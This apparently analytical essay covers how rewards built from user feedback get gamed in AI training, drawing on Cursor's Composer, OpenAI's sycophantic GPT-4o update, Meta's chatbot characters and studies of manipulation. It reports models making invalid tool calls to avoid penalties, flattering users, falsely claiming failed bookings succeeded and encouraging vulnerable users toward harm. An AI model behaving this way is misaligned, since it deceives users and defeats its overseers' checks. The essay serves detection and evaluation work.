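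The team also read the replies. The chatbot had become more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and it said goodbye again at each of the next turns. Users tend to give a heart as they leave, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. (Thumbs-up ratings cluster at the ends of conversations too, which is one reason why Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, judged them unsuitable as a direct reward for Meta's AI characters.)

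The farewells can't account for much of the 28% increase in hearts, though. If a reply with "bye" is twice as likely as average to earn a heart, adding "bye" to another 2% of replies should raise the total by about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone, since the biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Deleting the goodbyes would have removed the most obvious change but left most of the others in place. Warmth is also a poor guide to accuracy. Han and colleagues found that the reward model for hearts seemed poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

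Reading replies, counting how often one word appeared, and checking a helpfulness score exposed the problem, but the hearts did not. Of the three checks that exposed it, only the helpfulness score was part of the reward.

### Cursor's Composer

Cursor's method for Composer, which it described in March 2026, is much faster, with each cycle taking about five hours. In each cycle, Jackson and colleagues turn users' responses to the current version into rewards, update the model, test it for any serious decline, and release it. They report two ways Composer came to exploit the reward.

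Cursor had been discarding training examples in which its agent, Composer, made an invalid tool call (a request to read a file or run a command). On a task that Composer would probably fail, an invalid call therefore let it avoid a negative reward, and training made invalid calls more common on such tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

The same shortcut could easily damage failure detection. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tasks fail, and that the agent starts making an invalid tool call in half of those 200. If the company's failure report leaves out tasks with invalid calls, as the training data did, it will show 100 failures in 900 tasks. The reported failure rate will drop from 20% to 11%, even though the agent still fails 200 tasks.

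The other exploit was to ask questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. Sometimes that is the right thing to do, but the reward never made asking another question worse than editing, so Composer edited less and less until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. The simple reward for Cursor Tab also gives zero for doing nothing, but Tab's users, unlike Composer's, haven't asked for anything.

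Edit persistence wouldn't have revealed this, and might have improved. Suppose users make 100 requests, and the agent responds with 70 safe edits, of which 90% persist, and 30 risky edits, of which 40% persist. In total, 75 of the 100 edits persist. If the agent replaces 20 of the risky edits with questions that never lead to an edit, 67 of 80 edits persist. The persistence rate rises from 75% to 84%, but users end up with eight fewer lasting edits.

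Jackson and colleagues write that they caught the problem "through monitoring", and they show a chart of how often Composer edited code, which measures the agent's behavior rather than users' reactions to it. They don't explain how they discovered the broken tool calls.

Jackson and colleagues also report an A/B test of Composer 1.5. With the improved version, edits persisted 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. They don't say whether persistence and dissatisfied messages were also part of the reward. If they were, the gains don't show that the code got better. Users may also have complained less about the same edits because they waited less. Jackson and colleagues give no scores from Cursor's own benchmark for this comparison, which might have helped show whether the code improved.

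GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot. An early version trained by reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions padded with comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary comments. GitHub says the reward covered quality, relevance and helpfulness, so it may not have included user signals. Padding could still inflate a user signal such as the number of characters developers accept and keep, because they have little reason to delete a harmless comment.

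### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to it on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Adding thumbs ratings to the reward was one of several changes OpenAI made in the update. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI didn't report a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so it's hard to know how much that reward was to blame.

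User approval also decided which version OpenAI released. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such A/B tests, so at least this signal may have been used twice, first to train HH and then to choose it.

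HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against good test results and a favourable A/B test, and released the update. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

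Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night, two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and it started the rollback on Monday.

So the impressions of OpenAI's own testers, whom it overruled, and complaints from the public exposed the fault. Neither was part of the reward. Users approved of HH in a trial but loathed it a few days later, perhaps because flattery seems harmless in a single reply and people notice the pattern only when they compare conversations and see that the model flatters everyone. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical.

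The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March update because it didn't want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI relied on user signals before the thumbs ratings. A Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that the company had trained GPT-4o on which of two replies users preferred, a comparison that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users may have had good reasons to prefer these versions, such as clearer explanations, which the tests wouldn't measure, but their preference was not a sign that the model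 had become better at science.

OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B test looks good. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was still under pressure to raise usage in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

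### Do real users make gaming harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues accept that a reward based on real users is easier to exploit, since every step between the user's action and the reward can go wrong. But they argue that it is also harder for a model to exploit such a reward without being noticed. In a simulated coding environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is no evidence outside the benchmark to show that the score is wrong. Real users object when their work isn't done, and their complaints alert developers to each attempted exploit.

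The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a deployed video recommender, similarly argues that live feedback reflects real preferences and so reduces the risk of gaming. Its A/B test found that training on live feedback increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. The other measures were video views and time spent in the app. These results show that live feedback increased viewing, which is roughly what the system was rewarded for, but they can't show whether it reduced gaming.

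The argument is partly right, because a reward model can be wrong about how users will react, and using their actual reactions removes that error. Users also notice a lot. GPT-4o's most extreme flattery lasted only a few days, and a developer who asks for an edit and gets three questions will probably be annoyed.

Users can correct a flawed reward only if their objections affect it. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call presumably noticed the failure, but Cursor was discarding those examples. ChatGPT's users objected loudly on social media, but OpenAI's A/B test ratings had favored going ahead. Cursor's claim also depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues spell out: increasing the reward improves the model if the reward "truly captures what users want". A team needs to check whether that condition holds.

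A harder problem is that users can't object to a failure they don't see, and sometimes they give the signal before they could have seen it. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes notifications to get people to watch videos. Clicks depend heavily on details such as a celebrity's name or a specific number, so training on clicks can teach the model to include such details whether or not they match the video. Someone who taps on a false notification has rewarded it before finding out that it was false. *PushGen* put off reinforcement learning for this reason.

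Coding agents have the same problem over a longer period. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months. In the *SWE-chat* data, developers kept more of the agent's code in the sessions that introduced more vulnerabilities, which fits this worry. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That may be true of a web page that either loads or doesn't, but a developer who comes back after four hours to 2,000 changed lines will probably check whether the program runs and read very little of the code.

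Failures can also please the user. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for what it calls disempowerment, where the AI's influence on a person's beliefs, values or actions compromises their own judgement. Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations had severe potential for this, depending on the subject. According to the technology site The Decoder, conversations with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings would therefore reinforce its behaviour in these conversations more than in ordinary ones. The pattern reversed when there were signs that people had acted on what the AI told them. This suggests that later feedback can catch some of these failures, provided that the user experiences the consequences and connects them with the AI.

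One of the earliest warnings at OpenAI was a wave of admiring emails in March 2025, in which people told Altman and other leaders that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Some of the people it harmed came back every day and stayed for hours, which a retention measure would count as success. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may use it more to begin with. This evidence shows that heavy use and high approval can accompany serious harm, but it doesn't show that the thumbs reward caused any particular case.

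Real users are therefore good at exposing faults that get in their way, as long as someone monitors feedback that isn't part of the reward. They are much less likely to expose faults that they can't see or that they enjoy.

### Measuring the loss itself

None of these reports measures the signal's likelihood ratio before and after training. To do that, Meta would have needed to randomly sample replies with and without hearts from each of its three versions and have each reply judged independently. Average scores aren't enough, because even though hearts went up and helpfulness went down across the versions, a heart may have remained just as good a sign of a helpful reply within each version.

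Even without Meta's training, hearts would have been too rare to identify individual failures. Suppose users give hearts to 0.15% of good replies and 0.05% of bad ones. A heart is then three times as likely after a good reply, but 99.85% of good replies and 99.95% of bad ones get no heart, so a missing heart is only about 1.001 times as likely after a bad reply as after a good one. A signal this rare is useful only as an average over many replies, and Meta's training changed that average.

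The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement is a laboratory study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People judged a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgements or an imitation of them. In the programming experiment, ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The model was rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, which Wen and colleagues chose because the students also tended to write simple tests.

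After training, the programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but the students approved 47.9% of the wrong ones, up from 29.6%. They misjudged 45.7% of all programs, up from 31.3%. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model wrote code that was harder to read and could be wrong yet pass every test a student wrote. In two experiments with questions about long texts, approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2%.

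These figures allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. If half of the programs were wrong both before and after training, the students must have rejected about 33% of the correct programs before and 43.5% after. They rejected 70.4% of the wrong ones before and 52.1% after. The likelihood ratio of a rejection therefore fell from about 2.1 to 1.2, close to 1, where a rejection gives no information about whether a program is wrong. Assuming instead that 30% or 70% of the programs were wrong changes the result only slightly.

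Mistakes in the experiment may explain much of that drop. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. How much that incentive weakens a signal in a sound experiment, let alone in a working product, is still unknown. Finding out would require auditing the same signal across successive versions.

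## Measures kept out of training

Cursor charted how often Composer made edits and discovered that it was avoiding them. Some of OpenAI's testers talked to HH and sensed that something was off. Neither the edit rate nor the testers' impressions had been part of the reward, so training had not pushed either towards a good result. A held-out measure is one that a company deliberately keeps out of both training and the choice between versions.

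A measure kept out of training can distinguish between causes that produce the same usage signal. In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, acceptance rose from 72% to 78%, either because failures fell from 200 to 50 or because users accepted more of the same 200 failures. A reviewer who checked 200 random sessions would find about 10 failures in the first case and 40 in the second, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

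### What doesn't count as held out

A team needs a separate measure as well as fresh data. If it trains on January's sessions and tests on February's, it can find out whether the agent has only memorised January. But if it scores both months by user acceptance, users who overlook a certain kind of bug in January will overlook it in February too.

A guardrail metric is a measure that can block a release, such as a crash rate or a score on a safety test. Versions that do badly on it never reach users, so the released ones will tend to look a little better on it than they are.

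Companies also keep some users on an old version for comparison. In A/B tests of Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues typically gave 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one for a week. The company still has to choose what to measure in both groups, and having a comparison group does not keep acceptance out of training.

### What choosing between versions does to a measure

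If a company scores ten equally good versions of an agent, each on its own random sample of sessions, and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be too high by a median of about 1.5 standard errors and a mean of 1.54. Each score is the true value plus a roughly normal random error. The highest score falls below a given level only if all ten do. For that to happen half the time, each score needs a 93.3% chance of falling below the level, since 0.933^10 is about 0.5. In a normal distribution, 93.3% of values are less than 1.5 standard errors above the mean.

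The overstatement grows slowly with the number of versions, from 0.56 standard errors for two versions to 2.04 for thirty. This is why the best of thirty in the earlier example scored about 75% although its true acceptance rate was 72%. If the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. When true quality varies as much as the errors do, half of the lead is luck, and the best of ten scores about 1.1 standard errors too high. Scoring the winner again on new sessions removes this luck, but it doesn't correct a lasting fault in the measure, such as reviewers' fondness for heavily commented code.

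A guardrail puts less selection pressure on a measure than a ranking does. If the company blocks only versions that score more than one standard error below the expected value, it will block about 16% of equally good versions, and the remaining versions' scores will be only 0.29 standard errors too high on average.

A company may also move a measure into training because the measure works so well. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. Meta first used the survey to check Facebook's rules for guessing people's interests, and found that only 48.3% of the matches those rules predicted were real. It then trained a model to predict the survey answers and added the model's predictions to the formula that ranks videos. In an A/B test with over 10 million users,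 high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%.

The ranking now favours videos that the model predicts will do well in the survey, so a better survey result is no longer independent evidence that viewers are getting more interesting videos, though they may well have been. To check the new system as it had checked the old one, Meta would need a different question, such as whether people were still glad a week later that they had watched a video.

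### Version 12 of Meta's AI characters

Meta's AI characters are chatbots with personalities, which people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues developed them over 15 versions and reported one failure in unusual detail.

The main reward came from a model that predicts which of two replies an annotator would prefer. Before a release, the team calculated a win rate, which is how often a reward model rated the new version's reply higher than the old version's reply to the same message. A win rate of 50% means no change. The team had one reward model for user traffic, which came from the public, and another for internal traffic, which came from Meta's own testers and contractors. Successful versions typically had win rates between 50% and 65% on user traffic.

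Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on the reward model for user traffic but only 43.7% on the reward model for internal traffic. In the live A/B test, engagement depth (how much people used the characters if they used them at all) fell by 2.9%, and engagement breadth (the average share of days on which people used them) rose by only 0.05%. Version 11 had raised depth by 18.2% and breadth by 4.47%.

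Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot into kinds of replies that the reward model scored unreliably. The team kept the test conversations completely separate from the training conversations, so the misleading 70.7% did not come from memorised examples. The warning came from a reward model trained on different conversations.

The team then decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%, though another passage in the report gives the limit as 70%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and raised engagement again. This is weak evidence for the exact figure, because it rests on one failure and three successes, and the team changed its training data and annotator instructions at the same time.

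The ceiling also makes the win rate less informative. If the team adjusts training until each version wins about 60%, good and bad versions will have similar win rates. The gap between the two reward models may stay useful longer, but only until someone trains to close it.

A second warning sign was the number of replies containing emojis, which peaked in versions 11 and 12. The team then changed the annotators' instructions and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell. That was a sensible repair, but because Meta had aimed for a low count, getting one was no longer evidence that the characters had become less formulaic in other ways. It also isn't clear that emojis caused the trouble, since version 11 also had a high count and was among the most successful versions.

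In a separate experiment, the team deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Keeping a feature out of the reward therefore doesn't prevent training from changing it.

The team had also trained small models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. It found four biases that made these user-signal models unsuitable as direct rewards:

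- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do give one to the final answer, so the models favour long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up ratings, like hearts, cluster at the end of conversations, where both sides exchange pleasantries, so the models favour flattery.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, get a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as making images. A model can predict the reaction by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
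- The models pay too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply.

Meta still uses two of these models to help rank candidate replies, and the best candidates become training examples for the next version. Thumbs-up predictions therefore still influence training even though they are no longer part of the reward, so they are not a held-out measure.

A trained model used as a held-out measure can also go out of date. The preference model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons in the September batch, but on only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. On comparisons that annotators made during their own chats with the characters, agreement fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%, which is about chance. A team that froze this model in September to keep it independent would have gotten almost no information from it by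 December.

Human judgements also need care. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models against the verdicts of single annotators, accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On the comparisons where three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Disagreement between annotators had hidden a real gain, and it could hide a loss in the same way. However, unanimous cases are probably easier than average, so a test made only of them could miss subtle failures.

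The biggest limit of this example is that engagement was itself the goal. The A/B test showed that the reward model had mispredicted engagement, but it could not show whether the conversations benefited users. Engagement rose in seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the launch, but it would have risen whether the characters had become better company or just harder to stop talking to.

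Version 7 did worse than the model Meta had started from on benchmarks that had little to do with engagement. It scored 50.5% on a mathematics test, down from 68.0%, and 66.6% on a coding test, down from 86.0%. This may not matter much in a character for casual chat, but it would be a serious loss in a coding agent, and engagement figures alone would not show it.

### Diagnostics that share features with the reward

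A measure kept out of training can still lose its value if it depends on the same features as the reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.500, the level expected from guessing, to 0.072. The model had mostly stopped answering, with the share of questions that got a readable yes or no falling from 90% to 10.9%.

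Sahoo and Shenk had designed a diagnostic for this kind of problem, the Confidence Theater Score, which rates from 0 to 1 how much a reply looks like a lawyer's work, whether or not it is correct. It used the same three features as the reward, and in practice it depended almost entirely on length. Its average rose from 0.836 to 0.982. On a smaller set of 84 questions, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training, but afterwards almost all were close to 0.99 and almost none of the replies were correct. When nearly every reply gets the same score, nobody can use the score to find the bad ones. The rising average could still have served as a warning about the model as a whole, but only to someone who knew that a high score was a bad sign.

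A limit on reply length may explain much of the collapse. Replies could contain at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) in both training and testing, and the model was instructed to put its answer at the end. The reward favoured lengths beyond that limit, so replies grew until they reached it, often before the model had got to the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of room. Testing it again with a higher limit would settle this. They also used only one model and one random seed. These caveats don't affect the point about the diagnostic, because it saturated along with the length it was measuring.

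A measure that is independent of the reward can still miss failures if it scores them wrongly. During training, Sahoo and Shenk logged a correctness score that had no influence on the model, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Under this rule, the average on the 320 test questions fell only from 0.10 before training (50% right minus 40% wrong) to about 0.03 afterwards (7.2% minus 3.7%), even though the model had gone from answering half of the questions correctly to answering almost none. Plain accuracy, which counts a missing answer as a failure, revealed the problem early. On the set of 84 questions, it fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45 of the 476 training steps.

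Another check tested whether the model's citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names it extracted after training passed, including one that looks like a garbled version of a real landmark case. Only a search of a case database could show which cases exist.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against a learned reward model. According to Sahoo and Shenk's summary, true quality rose, peaked and then fell as training went on, while the reward model's score kept improving. A team that checks a held-out measure only once, while quality is still rising, will therefore get a reassuring result that soon stops being true.

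### What standard safety tests missed

A test can be completely separate from the reward and still miss the failures that training produces. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, to please users simulated by other language models. In one therapy-style setting, users described a harmful urge and wanted support for it. In another, they asked for a booking, and the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The other two covered advice on whether to do something risky, and political opinions.

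The model learned harmful ways to win approval in all four settings. It encouraged a recovering addict to take heroin before a stressful evening, and it told people that failed bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, in which higher scores are worse.

| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
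|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Political opinions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, only 2% of users exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The tests detected some of the harm in the therapy and political settings, where the model had learned to agree with people openly. They detected none in the booking setting, because lying about a failed booking is neither toxic nor agreement with someone's opinion. The model that had learned to talk people into risky actions scored better than the original model on all three tests.

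In the version of the therapy setting where only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users from notes about each user's history. When two users sent the same message about losing their temper, it gave sound advice to the one whose notes suggested independence, but told the one whose notes suggested gullibility that his wife should be more submissive. The public tests contain no such notes, so adding more questions to them would not have exposed the behaviour.

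A held-out measure therefore has to use the kinds of input the agent receives in real use. Even then, the average failure rate would barely change if the agent harmed only vulnerable users. If these users account for 2% of sessions, harming all of them would raise it by only two percentage points, and a random sample of 100 sessions would have a 13% chance of including none of them. A company that suspects such targeting would do better to sample vulnerable users separately.

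Safety training made the tests more misleading. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, in some runs as much as 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The test scores still fell well below the original model's, so a company using these tests as a guardrail would have judged the harmful model safer than the harmless original.

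The researchers also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data, with another language model as the judge. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead began talking people out of booking, for example by dwelling on how tiring subtitles can be at a film festival. The judge was worse at recognising this. Once a detector helps select training data, fewer alarms can mean that the agent has shifted to a kind of failure the detector misses.

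*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a company could detect but does not monitor for. The false bookings were detectable because the logs contained both the tool's error message and the model's claim of success. A simple program could have compared the two without asking the user or another language model for an opinion.

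Simulated users are cruder than real ones, and most people would not praise a chatbot for recommending heroin. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority who would is enough, and the result for 2% of users supports this, provided the model can tell who they are.

### School tests with and without stakes

American schools offer a much larger comparison between a rewarded measure and an independent one. In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass a state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results also counted in evaluations of teachers and principals. Students in the state took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) too, a federal test with no consequences for anyone. NAEP tests a sample of schools, gives each student only some of the questions, and reports no scores for individual students or schools.

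*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, roughly in line with the rest of the country. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43, clearly more than nationally, but the gains on the state test were larger still. Some of the improvement was therefore real, but measuring how much required the independent test.

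The gap between black and white students' scores was shrinking fast on the state test, but it had grown slightly on NAEP, where by 1998 it was about twice as large as on the state test.

The testing researcher Daniel Koretz explained in Education Week in 2008 how scores can become inflated even on a good test. A test samples a subject as a poll samples voters. If much depends on the result, teachers have a reason to focus on the sampled material and neglect the rest, and the sample then stops representing the subject. Texas made this easier by publishing each year's questions and asking very similar ones the next year.

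Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. This part of the study comes closest to measuring diagnostic value. For individual students, scores on the state mathematics test had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on an independent mathematics test. For school averages, the correlation was 0.02, so the state test gave practically no information about which schools were better at mathematics. School averages on the independent tests were strongly correlated with one another, at 0.71 to 0.88.

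Schools were under pressure to raise their averages, so it would make sense for the averages to be distorted most. But with only 20 schools, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. The schools came from one part of the state, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them. They still recommended that states occasionally give external tests to check their own, which they called audit testing.

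Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, followed a similar pattern. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) examined whether the test's large gains reflected real learning. Koretz later told Education Week that fourth-grade reading scores on the state test had risen sharply from 1992 to 1994, while NAEP scores slipped slightly. Teachers seem to have known why. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

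A chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) concludes from Koretz's work with Laura Hamilton that evidence that a test is valid when little depends on it is not enough to justify using it when a lot does. Meta's 0.95 correlation between predicted and actual hearts was low-stakes evidence, because it came from versions that Meta hadn't trained on hearts.

Independent tests have faults too. Students may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, although Klein and colleagues point out that this should affect every year about equally, so it shouldn't change the trend. A change in who takes the test is a more serious problem. According to Wise, Kentucky excluded some students with disabilities or limited English from the NAEP reading test. These students made up 3.9% of its fourth-graders in 1994 and 8.9% in 1998. Kentucky's average rose by 5.9 points in that time. If the additional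 5% would have scored 40 points below the rest, leaving them out accounts for about two of those points. An AI company would make the same mistake if its reviewers skipped sessions that were too long to read.

People can also disagree about what an independent measure implies. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that another RAND team had celebrated Texas's NAEP results shortly before Klein and colleagues published their findings. That team had compared states after adjusting for students' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues were asking whether the gains on Texas's own test were real. Texas could compare well with other states even if those gains were not real.

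### Whether acting on a measure turns it into a target

A held-out measure is useful only if someone acts on it, but acting on it can make it a target, as the emoji count at Meta illustrates. How much pressure this puts on the measure depends on how much information flows back to whoever is optimizing, so a measure can be acted on without fully becoming a target.

Using a measure to block or allow a release passes on at most one bit of information. Using it to pick the best of ten versions passes on up to 3.3 bits. Using it to score 10,000 training examples passes on thousands of times more, and the scores also determine which replies the model is trained to imitate.

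Even a test that reports only pass or fail becomes less reliable when a team can retake it. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that resubmits it ten times with trivial changes has about a 40% chance of getting it through. This is one reason operators of secret test sets limit the number of attempts.

NAEP informed debates about education policy for years without becoming unreliable in the way the state tests did. Politicians had reasons to want good results, but NAEP produced no scores for individual classes or schools, so teachers gained nothing by preparing students for it. A measure can therefore influence important decisions and stay fairly reliable if the people or programs doing the work aren't rewarded for raising it. Klein and colleagues suggested that states use one set of measures for decisions about students and another, based on samples and administered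 by outsiders, for decisions about teachers and schools. An AI company could likewise use one measure to choose between versions and have different people use another to estimate the failure rate.

Alarms are harder to handle because a company can't ignore one just to keep the measure out of training. When Cursor saw Composer's editing rate fall, it had to change the reward. If the rate then recovers, Cursor will know that the change had its intended effect, but not whether the additional edits were any good, since the new reward discourages the agent from avoiding edits. To find out, Cursor would need a measure it hadn't used to fix the reward, such as a review of whether the tasks got done. It can still use the editing rate as a guardrail. But a company with only one held-out measure may have none left after its first serious alarm, so it needs to start tracking a second one early enough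 to know its normal range by then.

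## Random exploration and complete logs

If an agent has learned to stay silent in some situations, or to take the same approach every time, reviewing its sessions won't show how the alternatives would have turned out. As Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) put it in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, "nothing is learned about unexplored actions". A company can learn about some of these alternatives by having the system choose at random in a small share of sessions and recording the probability of each choice.

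### Suggestions that nobody sees

In 2025, Cursor trained Tab, its code-suggestion model, to withhold suggestions that users were unlikely to accept. Jackson and colleagues report that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

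The stated aim, to make fewer unwanted suggestions, was worthwhile. If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. But the log can't show whether the new model was right to suggest nothing in the other 210 cases. A developer who needed a suggestion and didn't get one has nothing to reject, so this kind of failure leaves no usage signal.

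Withholding output can also make a rejection weaker evidence of failure. In an earlier example, users accepted 80% of 800 successes, 70% of 100 subtle failures and 10% of 100 blatant ones. Suppose the agent learns to withhold its output in the blatant cases and changes nothing else. Users now accept 710 of 900 outputs, so the acceptance rate rises from 72% to 79%. They reject 30% of the remaining failures and 20% of the successes, so the likelihood ratio of a rejection falls from 3 to 1.5. Both changes occur even though the agent completes no more tasks and users are as careful as before.

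JetBrains, which makes code editors, uses a small model to filter out suggestions that developers would probably reject. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested the filter in three programming languages. Acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48%, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. The declines weren't statistically significant, with only 62 to 151 users in each group, but they are what one would expect if the filter also hid some useful suggestions. The filter also makes it harder to train a better one, because JetBrains has to switch it off to collect unbiased examples. This makes the product much worse for users, so the training set stays small.

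A filter can also change whose judgements the company collects. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a model for hiding suggestions that developers are likely to reject, and one of its two most important inputs is how often the developer has accepted suggestions before. A developer who rejects many suggestions because she reads them carefully might therefore see fewer, and the users best at spotting failures would supply the least data.

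Microsoft's Copilot team has partial workarounds for this problem. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the team counts how many suggestions each user sees, accepts, dismisses and ignores, so it can tell when the acceptance rate rises but users accept fewer suggestions. When the editor stopped repeating ignored suggestions in a different form, dismissals fell by 22.4% with no significant change in acceptances, so the change was probably an improvement.

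The team also replays past situations to see when a new model makes no suggestion. This is probably a loss where the user accepted the earlier suggestion and a gain where the user rejected it. The test can't assess missing suggestions in situations where the earlier version made none either. Two of 25 surveyed users mentioned inconsistent coverage, including missing suggestions for apparent edits.

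### Feedback loops in recommender systems

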